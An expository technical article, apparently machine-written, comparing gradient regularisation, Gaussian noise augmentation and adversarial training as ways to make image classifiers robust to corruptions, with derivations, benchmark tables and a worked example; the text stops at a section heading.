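# Gradient regularisation, Gaussian noise augmentation and adversarial training as routes to robustness against image corruptions

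## The three training methods and how corruption robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier can be very accurate on clean test photographs but much less accurate when the pictures are noisy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 95.1% of the clean test pictures correctly and 74.6% of the corrupted ones. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, accuracy dropped from 86.6% on clean pictures to 47.5% on corrupted ones.

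Researchers have tried to close this gap by changing how the network trains. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on how steeply the network's error varies with the pixels. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training pictures. Adversarial training replaces each training picture with a nearby one chosen to make the error as large as possible. All three make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in the image. Kireev and colleagues compared them and found that the gradient penalty had a limited effect and "cannot explain the accuracy gains" of the other methods. Theory gives some reason to expect that it would, because Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both become forms of gradient penalty as their perturbations shrink to zero.

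### Loss, input gradient and norms

A network receives a picture x as a list of numbers, three colour values per pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, so its list contains n = 3,072 numbers. The loss ℓ(x, y; θ) is a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on picture x with correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Ordinary training uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

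The input gradient, written ∇ₓℓ, is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Computing it by backpropagation takes about as much compute as a normal training step.

Two norms measure the size of a change to a picture. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, adding 1/255 (one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file) to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture is a change of about 0.004 in ℓ∞ and about 0.22 in ℓ2. A radius of 0.1 is therefore large in ℓ∞ but tiny in ℓ2.

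### What each method minimises

Gradient regularisation minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\rVert_2^2\,\right],$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the training pictures and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun introduced the idea in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, put it into the cross-entropy form above and tested it as a defence against deliberately misleading images. The old name describes the training step. A first pass of differentiation produces the input gradient, whose squared length is the penalty. A second pass differentiates that penalty with respect to the weights, which means differentiating through the whole of the first pass.

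There is a cheaper route. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, take the direction d of the input gradient, move the picture a short distance h along it, and use the change in loss to estimate the penalty:

$$\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x)\rVert_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2.$$

If d is treated as a constant, two ordinary backpropagation passes are enough. On CIFAR-10 networks, this ran roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The resulting penalty differs slightly from the exact one because it also depends on the loss a short distance from the clean image, so it discourages some of the curvature between the two points. The exact penalty depends only on the gradient at the clean image. That gradient can be misleading in networks built from ReLUs, which are units that output zero for negative inputs and pass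 positive inputs through unchanged. Finlay and Oberman note that the loss of such a network may rise quickly a short distance away even where the local gradient is small.

Gaussian augmentation has no penalty term. It minimises the ordinary loss on noisy pictures,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\,\ell(x+d,y;\theta)\,\right],$$

and the training step is as simple as the formula suggests: draw an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation σ for every colour value, add it, keep the label, and train as usual. What varies is how much of each batch gets the noise. In the 100% version every picture does, as the formula has it, and in the 50% version half of them stay clean. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add noise to every picture but first draw σ itself at random,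 uniformly between zero and an upper bound, so that some pictures are almost clean. Kireev and colleagues regard this as something between the 50% and 100% schemes. Results published under the one name "Gaussian augmentation" can thus come from three different procedures.

Adversarial training replaces the average over random changes with a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\,\right].$$

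Here the radius ε is the largest change allowed, and p specifies the norm used to measure it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method this form, in which an inner maximisation searches for the worst change δ and an outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practice relies on approximations that follow the input gradient. The oldest takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the worst change within an ℓ∞ radius would push every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

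$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell).$$

The ℓ2 counterpart, the fast gradient method (FGM), moves the picture a distance ε in the direction of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each, and moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the permitted region. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed picture as if it were an ordinary example. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and perturbed pictures equal weight in the loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed ones.

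One-step training has a known failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to FGSM but not to PGD. This is a minor concern at small radii. Kireev and colleagues, who focused on small radii, used one step in almost all their training and ten-step PGD only for ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

The average loss under random noise can be much lower than the worst-case loss. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its expected overlap with any fixed direction, including the gradient, is zero, and it often barely raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM pictures. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 17.9%, while training with a random change of plus or minus ε to each pixel reduced it only to 86.2%. These results are for worst-case pictures, so they do not show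 that training with noise is equally ineffective against blur or snow.

### Computing cost

Gaussian augmentation adds almost no computation beyond drawing random numbers. One-step adversarial training needs an extra gradient computation per batch, which in principle doubles the work, but Kireev and colleagues measured smaller increases over standard training, from 0.8 to 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9 to 5.8 hours on ImageNet-100. Each further PGD step adds another gradient computation.

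The gradient penalty saves computation only in comparison with many-step adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman needed about 2.1 hours to train a standard network, 5.2 hours with their finite-difference penalty, and between 10.8 and 12.1 hours with seven-step adversarial training. On full ImageNet, the penalty raised training time from 20 hours to about 33. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that gradient regularisation achieves over 90% of the adversarial robustness of the best ImageNet models with 63% of the computation, provided that the network's activation functions are smooth. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's penalty took about 2.5 times as long as standard training, while one-step adversarial training took about 1.6 times as long in the measurements of Kireev and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and hardware,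 so this comparison is rough. Since one step is enough at the small radii that help with corruptions, training time gives little reason to prefer the penalty here.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Nearly all the evidence on corruption robustness comes from two test sets introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The sets use image-processing code to apply 15 corruptions, in four groups, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures. Each corruption has five severities, so every picture has 75 corrupted versions. The table lists the corruptions with the average ℓ2 distance between corrupted and clean CIFAR-10 pictures at the mildest and harshest severities, as measured by Kireev and colleagues.

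| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | ℓ2 distance, severity 1 | ℓ2 distance, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light | 2.19 | 5.34 |
| Noise | Shot noise | the graininess of light itself | 1.67 | 5.13 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors | 3.08 | 8.20 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a picture out of focus | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| Blur | Glass blur | a frosted window | 4.70 | 6.28 |
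| Blur | Motion blur | a moving camera | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | rapid approach to the object | 3.04 | 5.40 |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 2.92 | 12.17 |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on the lens | 6.86 | 10.26 |
| Weather | Fog | fog | 2.81 | 10.20 |
| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | 2.26 | 12.95 |
| Digital | Contrast | changing lighting conditions | 2.80 | 9.51 |
| Digital | Elastic transform | stretching of small regions | 7.37 | 4.76 |
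| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution image | 1.25 | 3.04 |
| Digital | JPEG | lossy compression | 1.59 | 2.38 |

These are computer-generated imitations, though they are sometimes called natural corruptions. The fog, for instance, comes from an algorithm that draws random cloud-like textures. It is unsettled how far gains on these imitations carry over to real photographs. In earlier work cited by Kireev and colleagues, Taori and colleagues (2020) observed that improvements on synthetic shifts do not necessarily transfer to real ones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) found a case where robustness to synthetic blur helped on naturally blurred pictures.

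Two summary scores are in common use. Write E for the error rate on corruption c at severity s. Corruption accuracy is the plain average,

$$1-\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s},$$

and mean corruption error (mCE) first divides the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

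Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. Hendrycks and Dietterich found 76.7% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to stop hard corruptions from dominating the average, and it makes a point of error count for more on corruptions where AlexNet did well. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet baseline, so papers usually report corruption accuracy for it.

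Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that research groups have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines. JPEG compression is one difference that can greatly affect accuracy. The published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise is also compressed. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can hardly tell the two kinds of picture apart.

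A more basic problem with scoring Gaussian augmentation on these benchmarks is that Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark to measure performance on corruptions new to the network, so they discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. Ford and colleagues therefore leave Gaussian noise out of their overall score. Kireev and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because noise training also helps with the other noises. The ImageNet results of Ford and colleagues support this argument: with corruptions added in memory, noise training raised accuracy by 27 to 29 points on each of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. An average over all 15 corruptions therefore overstates the robustness of noise-trained networks, and the blur, weather and digital groups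 allow a fairer comparison.

### How far corrupted pictures lie from clean ones

The distances in the table range from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest change in brightness, with a mean of about 5 over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Distance is a poor predictor of difficulty. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Kireev and colleagues correctly classified 93.3% of the images with altered brightness but only 47.1% of those with Gaussian noise, even though the noisy images are on average closer to the originals. For elastic transforms, the distance even shrinks as severity rises.

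Gaussian augmentation adds noise of about the same size as the corruptions. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√n, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.77 at σ = 0.05 and 5.54 at σ = 0.1. Adversarial training worked best on CIFAR-10-C with a much smaller ℓ2 radius of about 0.1, roughly one-fiftieth the size of a typical corruption. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by less than half a step on the 256-level scale. Yet training at this radius raised accuracy on corrupted images from 74.6% to 83.4%.

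That is hard to reconcile with adversarial training's protection against worst-case changes, which does not extend far beyond the training radius. It also makes the gradient penalty a plausible alternative. A radius of 0.1 looks small enough for the slope at the clean image to be nearly all that matters. If so, penalising that slope should work about as well.

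## Theory: what each method amounts to when perturbations are small

Whether a radius of 0.1 counts as small depends on the network as well as on the number. The argument that turns adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation into gradient penalties starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near a clean picture by its value there, a correction for slope and a correction for curvature. For a change δ to the pixels,

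$$\ell(x+\delta,y)=\ell(x,y)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\dots$$

Here g is the input gradient ∇ₓℓ(x, y), and H is the Hessian, the n × n matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of colour values. H measures how the slope changes as x changes. Halving δ halves the slope term and quarters the curvature term, so if g is not zero, the slope term dominates once δ is small enough.

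Adversarial training chooses the perturbation δ to make the slope term as large as possible. Gaussian noise is as likely to point down the slope as up it, so its slope term averages to zero and the curvature term is the lowest-order term that remains. Most of the differences between the two methods at small perturbations follow from this.

### Adversarial training: a penalty on the size of the gradient

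Without the curvature term, the inner problem of adversarial training simplifies to finding the change δ of size at most ε that maximises gᵀδ. With an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along the gradient, and gᵀδ equals ε‖g‖₂. With an ℓ∞ limit, the best δ is the FGSM step. Each colour value i then contributes ε|gᵢ|, for a total of ε‖g‖₁.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the linear problem for every ℓp norm:

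$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;\ell(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_q,\qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other. Under an ℓ1 limit, the worst-case change would alter only the most sensitive colour value, so the method would penalise only the largest entry of the gradient. Lyu and colleagues preferred an ℓ2 limit because it treats all directions alike, whereas an ℓ1 limit restrains one direction at a time.

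The same formula appears as Lemma 2 of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019). The paper attributes the dual norm to the fact that a worst-case perturbation is fitted to the gradient entry by entry, so the contributions of thousands of pixels add up, whereas random ones would mostly cancel. This also explains why the same numerical radius has such different effects in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖g‖₁ can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times as large as ‖g‖₂, with the maximum reached when all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude.

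Simon-Gabriel and colleagues go on to connect the lemma to training. Their Proposition 3 concerns the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gives clean and perturbed pictures equal weight. Substituting the first-order formula for the perturbed half gives

$$\tfrac12\,\ell(x,y)+\tfrac12\,\ell(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;\ell(x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\lVert g\rVert_q.$$

The weight is ε/2 because only half of the loss comes from perturbed images, and the clean half adds no penalty. Training on perturbed images alone, as Mądry and colleagues do, gives the full weight ε. A gradient penalty meant to match an adversarially trained network will therefore be off by a factor of two if its weight is based on the wrong recipe.

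One-step adversarial training applies this penalty without computing it. With an ℓ2 limit, the training step treats the displacement as a constant, so to first order the weight derivative of the perturbed loss equals the weight derivative of the clean loss plus ε times the weight derivative of ‖g‖₂. An explicit penalty on ‖g‖₂ would produce the same update but would require the second pass of double backpropagation.

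The match with gradient regularisation is less exact than the proposition suggests. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted small changes in the input to leave the output unchanged, so as to improve a network's performance on unseen test images rather than to resist deliberate attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify double backpropagation with training on ℓ2 attacks, but its usual penalty is the squared norm of the gradient, while the Taylor expansion gives the norm itself. Finlay and Oberman also square the dual norm.

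Squaring the gradient norm changes how strongly the penalty acts on each image. With a penalty of ε‖g‖, a given small reduction in ‖g‖ lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the gradient is large or small. With λ‖g‖², the same reduction lowers the penalty in proportion to ‖g‖, so images with steep loss dominate and images with shallow loss have little effect. The two penalties act equally strongly on an image only if λ = ε/(2‖g‖), a value that differs from image to image.

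One version of adversarial training does correspond to the squared norm. Suppose an attacker may move the image any distance but incurs a penalty of ‖δ‖₂²/(4λ). Maximising gᵀδ minus this penalty gives δ = 2λg and a net gain of λ‖g‖₂². Gradient regularisation thus resembles training against an attacker who moves images further when their loss gradients are larger and barely moves those with small gradients, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the same radius for every image.

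### Gaussian augmentation: a penalty on curvature

For Gaussian noise, replace δ by a random vector d whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and average the expansion over d. The slope term gᵀd averages to zero. In the curvature term, the products dᵢdⱼ for different entries also average to zero, because the entries are independent, and each dᵢ² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives:

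$$\mathbb{E}_d\,\ell(x+d,y)\;\approx\;\ell(x,y)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the total curvature over any full set of perpendicular directions. The third-order term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, so the next correction is of order σ⁴.

The small-noise penalty has weight σ²/2 when every image in a batch is noisy and σ²/4 when only half are. Ford and colleagues draw the noise level uniformly between zero and σ_max, so the average of σ² is σ_max²/3 and the weight is σ_max²/6. With σ_max set equal to σ, the weight differs by up to a factor of three across these procedures.

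The trace measures the curvature of the loss surface, while a squared-gradient penalty measures its slope. The two can differ, because a surface can be steep without curving, or level at a point where it curves sharply. Turning the trace into a gradient penalty therefore requires a further argument, which depends on the loss function and the network.

### Squared error and Bishop's argument

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, gave the classic version, for networks trained to predict numbers. (Tikhonov regularisation is a general name for penalties on squared derivatives of a fitted function.) Take one output f(x) and the loss ½(f(x) − y)². Differentiating twice and summing the diagonal gives

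$$\mathrm{tr}\,H=\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert_2^2+(f-y)\,\Delta f,$$

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each pixel. The squared gradient is never negative. The residual term (f − y)Δf can be negative without limit, so it would make a poor penalty if anyone tried to minimise it directly.

Bishop's observation was that the residual term disappears at the minimum. Without noise, the function that minimises squared error gives, for each input, the average of the labels that occur with it. Adding a penalty of order σ² shifts that function by an amount of order σ². At the new minimum the average of f − y is therefore itself of order σ², and since the residual term already carries a factor σ²/2, its contribution is of order σ⁴ and drops out with the other neglected terms. Individual errors may stay large as long as they cancel on average. (Bishop's printed formula has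 a stray factor of ½ on the residual term, which makes no difference once the term has gone.)

The argument assumes plentiful data, a network flexible enough to represent the average label, and training that reaches the minimum. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, reach the same penalty by assuming instead that the network fits every training label almost exactly, so each residual is near zero. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that if predictions are too high or too low on average, the residual term may not cancel and can even reward very large curvature.

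Even where Bishop's argument holds, the remaining noise penalty is on the gradient of the network's output, ∇ₓf, whereas gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss, which here is (f − y)∇ₓf. When the network fits an image perfectly, the loss gradient is zero, so the gradient regularisation penalty is also zero, but the noise penalty still favours a flatter output.

### Cross-entropy and ReLU networks

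Image classifiers use cross-entropy, and for them the step from curvature to squared gradients is cleaner. A classifier computes a score for each class k, called a logit and written zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₖ. The loss for label y is

$$\ell(x,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Each unit in a ReLU network is linear on either side of zero input, so near a typical image each logit is exactly a linear function of the pixels. Let wₖ be the gradient of logit k with respect to the pixels, and let w̄ = Σₖpₖwₖ be the average of these gradients weighted by the network's predicted probabilities pₖ. The gradient of the loss for label k is then w̄ − wₖ.

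Now differentiate again. The term −z_y is linear, so it contributes no curvature, and the label disappears from the calculation. All the curvature comes from the logarithm:

$$H=\sum_k p_k\,(w_k-\bar w)(w_k-\bar w)^{\top},\qquad \mathrm{tr}\,H=\sum_k p_k\,\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert_2^2=\sum_k p_k\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x,k)\rVert_2^2.$$

The last expression averages the squared norm of the input gradient over the classes, treating each in turn as the correct one and weighting it by the network's predicted probability. The trace is thus the expected squared gradient norm when labels are drawn from the model's predictions. For a ReLU network, this holds exactly at any image that does not lie on a kink, regardless of how well the network has been trained.

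*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derived this Hessian in matrix form and proved that it is positive semidefinite, meaning that the loss never curves downward in any direction. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) had already proved this for networks of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, and noted that the Hessian's rank is at most about the number of classes. The formula above shows why. With ten classes, the ten vectors wₖ − w̄ have a weighted average of zero, so they span at most nine directions.

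The loss of a CIFAR-10 network is therefore locally curved in at most nine of 3,072 directions. At σ = 0.05, the noise component within those nine directions has a typical length of only about 0.05 × √9 = 0.15. Nearly all of the noise lies in the other directions, which leave the predicted probabilities unchanged as long as the noise doesn't cross a kink.

The identity has a counterpart in statistics, where the expected outer product of gradients under a model's own predictions is the Fisher information. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, study it for derivatives with respect to weights, but the algebra is the same for pixels. They warn against the common shortcut of replacing labels drawn from the model with the true label. The resulting matrix resembles a sample estimate of the Fisher information but is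 not one, because the label "is a training label and not a sample from the model's predictive distribution", and it need not capture useful information about curvature.

Lyu and colleagues linked adversarial training to noise by expanding the ℓ2 attack to second order and replacing the Hessian with the outer product of the true-label gradient with itself. They concluded that the second-order term resembles the penalty from Gaussian noise. The replacement ignores the curvature of the softmax probabilities, which can be most of the total curvature. Their experiments did not show a reliable link either. With noise of σ = 0.3, training on ℓ2 perturbations cut one network's error on handwritten digits from 2.42% to 1.29%, but on CIFAR-10 the error only fell from 16.88% to 16.80%.

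*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to noise added at every layer of a network. Each layer contributes a term to the explicit penalty, combining the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits and the derivatives of the logits with respect to that layer's values. Keeping only the input layer's term recovers the trace formula above. In networks with 256 units per layer, the explicit penalty was larger than everything it leaves out, both at random initialisation and through the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of noise also had nearly the same test loss over training as those trained with noise. However, the penalty could be larger than the remainder and still miss a substantial part of the noise's effect, and a linear approximation should be most accurate for wide networks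 early in training.

### Three penalties from one family

For a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy loss, the small-perturbation results are:

| Method | Term added to the clean loss | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient regularisation | λ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖₂² | true label |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius ε | ε‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖₂ | true label |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ radius ε | ε‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖₁ | true label |
| Gaussian augmentation, 100% | (σ²/2) Σₖ pₖ‖∇ₓℓ(x, k)‖₂² | all classes, weighted by the network's predictions |

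All three methods penalise input gradients, and they are equivalent only in this sense. Their objectives differ in how the penalty scales: doubling ε doubles the adversarial penalty, while doubling σ quadruples the noise penalty. Adversarial training also penalises a norm of the gradient, whereas the other two methods penalise squares. The noise penalty ignores the true label, so it acts on different images.

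A two-class linear classifier shows how much this matters. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive when the classifier is right and grows with p, the probability it gives the correct class. Let the weight vector w have norm 1, so moving the image by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 0.1. The loss gradient then has norm 1 − p for the true label and p for the wrong one. The average of the squared norms, weighted by the predicted probability of each label, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

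| Margin | Gradient norm (adversarial training) | Squared norm (gradient regularisation) | Expected squared norm (Gaussian augmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (confidently wrong) | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.105 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 (confidently right) | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| 4 (very confidently right) | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |

Gradient regularisation penalises the confidently wrong picture 55 times as heavily as the confidently right one. The ratio is about 7 for adversarial training. Gaussian augmentation penalises the two equally, and its penalty is greatest for pictures the model is undecided about. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived the p(1 − p) formula for logistic regression in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* and observed that it favours both small weights and confident predictions.

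The table also shows the error from using the true-label squared gradient in place of the curvature, a shortcut that Kunstner and colleagues warn against. At a margin of 2, the squared gradient is 0.014 and the curvature is 0.105, more than seven times as large.

### A worked example: margin 2, 3,072 pixels

This example assumes that the correctly and confidently classified picture, with margin 2, has 3,072 colour values, as CIFAR-10 pictures do. Its clean loss is 0.1269. The worst ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.1 lowers the margin to 1.9 and raises the loss to 0.1394, an increase of about 0.0125. The first-order formula gives an increase of 0.1 × 0.119 = 0.0119, about 96% of the actual increase.

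Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 2.77, nearly 28 times that of the adversarial change. But it affects the margin only through its component along w, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.05. This component raises the margin about half the time and lowers it otherwise, and the two effects on the loss nearly cancel, leaving an average increase of ½ × 0.05² × 0.105, or about 0.00013.

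The short worst-case change therefore raises the loss about 95 times as much as the long random one. Noise would need a σ of about 0.48, nearly half the full range of a pixel, to raise the average loss by 0.0125. A worst-case change as long as the σ = 0.05 noise would push the picture across the boundary to a margin of −0.77 and raise the loss by about 1.02, which is about 7,800 times as much as the noise raises it. The half-space formula, which links a classifier's error rate in noise to the distance of its nearest error, is based on similar geometry.

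The number of pixels matters only through the length of the noise. With the weight norm held at 1, the noise on a picture with ten times as many pixels would be √10 times as long but would raise the loss by the same amount on average. Noise therefore becomes weaker relative to an attack of the same length as pictures get larger.

The example also shows how poorly a single penalty strength can imitate a fixed radius. Gradient regularisation would need λ = 0.42 to push down this picture's gradient norm as hard as adversarial training with ε = 0.1 does, and λ = 0.057 for the picture with margin −2. A λ tuned to one picture is therefore wrong for the other by a factor of about seven.

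### What the expansions leave out

The formulas are exact only as the perturbation size approaches zero. Whether they hold at practical sizes depends on the activation function, the type of perturbation and the steepness of the network.

With smooth activation functions, the logits are curved as well as the softmax, which adds a residual term to the Hessian, Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. This term depends on the true label and can have either sign, as in the squared-error case. Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on its size, again for derivatives with respect to weights. The bound shrinks as the prediction errors or the curvature of the logits shrink, and it is zero when the network fits the data perfectly. If a smooth network still makes sizeable errors, the trace can therefore differ from the expected squared gradient at order σ², however small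 σ is.

ReLU networks avoid that term at almost every picture, because the kinks occupy zero volume in the space of pictures and a given picture practically never sits on one. Singla and colleagues set the kinks aside on this ground. Noise of finite size does cross them, though. A formula used by Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, gives the consequence for a single unit. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average output is

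$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. For a unit exactly at its kink, with μ = 0, noise raises the average output by 0.40s. One standard deviation away the rise is 0.083s, and at two it is 0.008s. The local formula predicts no change in any of these cases.

For one picture, the effect becomes negligible once σ is much smaller than the distance to the nearest kink. But across the many units of a deep network and the many pictures in training, the share of units close enough to a kink to matter grows in proportion to σ. Each of them shifts by an amount proportional to σ, so the total effect is of order σ², the same order as the penalty. Bishop's averaging argument would cancel this effect if the predicted probabilities matched the true class frequencies. Otherwise, the trace formula may not describe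 noise training at σ = 0.05 or 0.1.

Kinks also limit what a positive semidefinite Hessian implies. Between kinks the loss is convex, so the first-order formula cannot overestimate the damage from an attack that stays there. But the slope can drop abruptly at a kink, so the loss as a whole need not be convex, and the formula may overestimate the damage from an attack that crosses one.

Away from kinks, the noise formula stays fairly accurate even when the noise is not very small. Its next term for the linear classifier is (σ⁴/8)‖w‖₂⁴ p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)), which is negative when the classifier's confidence is below about 79% and positive above it. This agrees with Wager and colleagues, who found the quadratic formula generally very accurate, but somewhat too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

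The attack formula loses accuracy more easily than the trace formula for noise. For the linear classifier, the ratio of the curvature term to the slope term is ε‖w‖₂p/2, or about 4% in the worked example. The radius matters only through the product ε‖w‖₂, the distance by which the attack moves the margin. If the weight norm rises from 1 to 20 while the margin stays at 2 and the radius at 0.1, the attack reduces the margin to zero. The loss then rises by 0.57, while the first-order formula gives 0.24. For the same classifier, noise with σ = 0.05 raises the loss by 0.056 on average, and the trace formula gives 0.052.

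The first-order estimate is less accurate when the classifier is confident. A classifier with weight norm 100 and a margin of 10 is almost certain of its answer, and its loss gradient has a norm of only 0.0045. Yet a change of length 0.1 can move the picture to the decision boundary and raise the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times the first-order prediction. A gradient penalty would be almost zero on this picture, but adversarial training at radius 0.1 would find the change that reaches the boundary and train on the result.

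Measurements on an ordinary network suggest that at a radius of 0.1, curvature can affect the loss as well as slope. Yao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with batches of 16. On those pictures, the input gradient had a norm of 0.05 and the largest curvature in any direction was 2.69. On test pictures, the figures were 20.41 and 200.7. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, a step of 0.1 gives a slope term of 0.005 and a curvature term of 0.013 on training pictures, and about 2.0 and 1.0 on test pictures. This estimate is rough, because the published figures summarise whole sets of pictures and the two directions may not align. Singla and colleagues proved that they nearly coincide for confident predictions among many classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten.

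Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at any finite radius, though the small CIFAR-10 networks they trained behaved much as the first-order formula predicts.

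## Tests of the equivalence on trained networks

The experiments in this section measure resistance to adversarial attack, not to corruptions. Researchers train one network with a gradient penalty and another on worst-case perturbations, then compare their robust accuracy, the share of test pictures each classifies correctly under attack. If the accuracies are similar, a gradient penalty can replace adversarial training as a defence against small worst-case changes, but it may still do worse on fog or blur. Corruptions are usually many times larger than these attacks and do not follow the gradient, so two networks with equal robust accuracy can respond differently to a large loss of contrast. The experiments also provide little evidence about Gaussian augmentation because few of them include it.

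### Small ReLU networks on CIFAR-10

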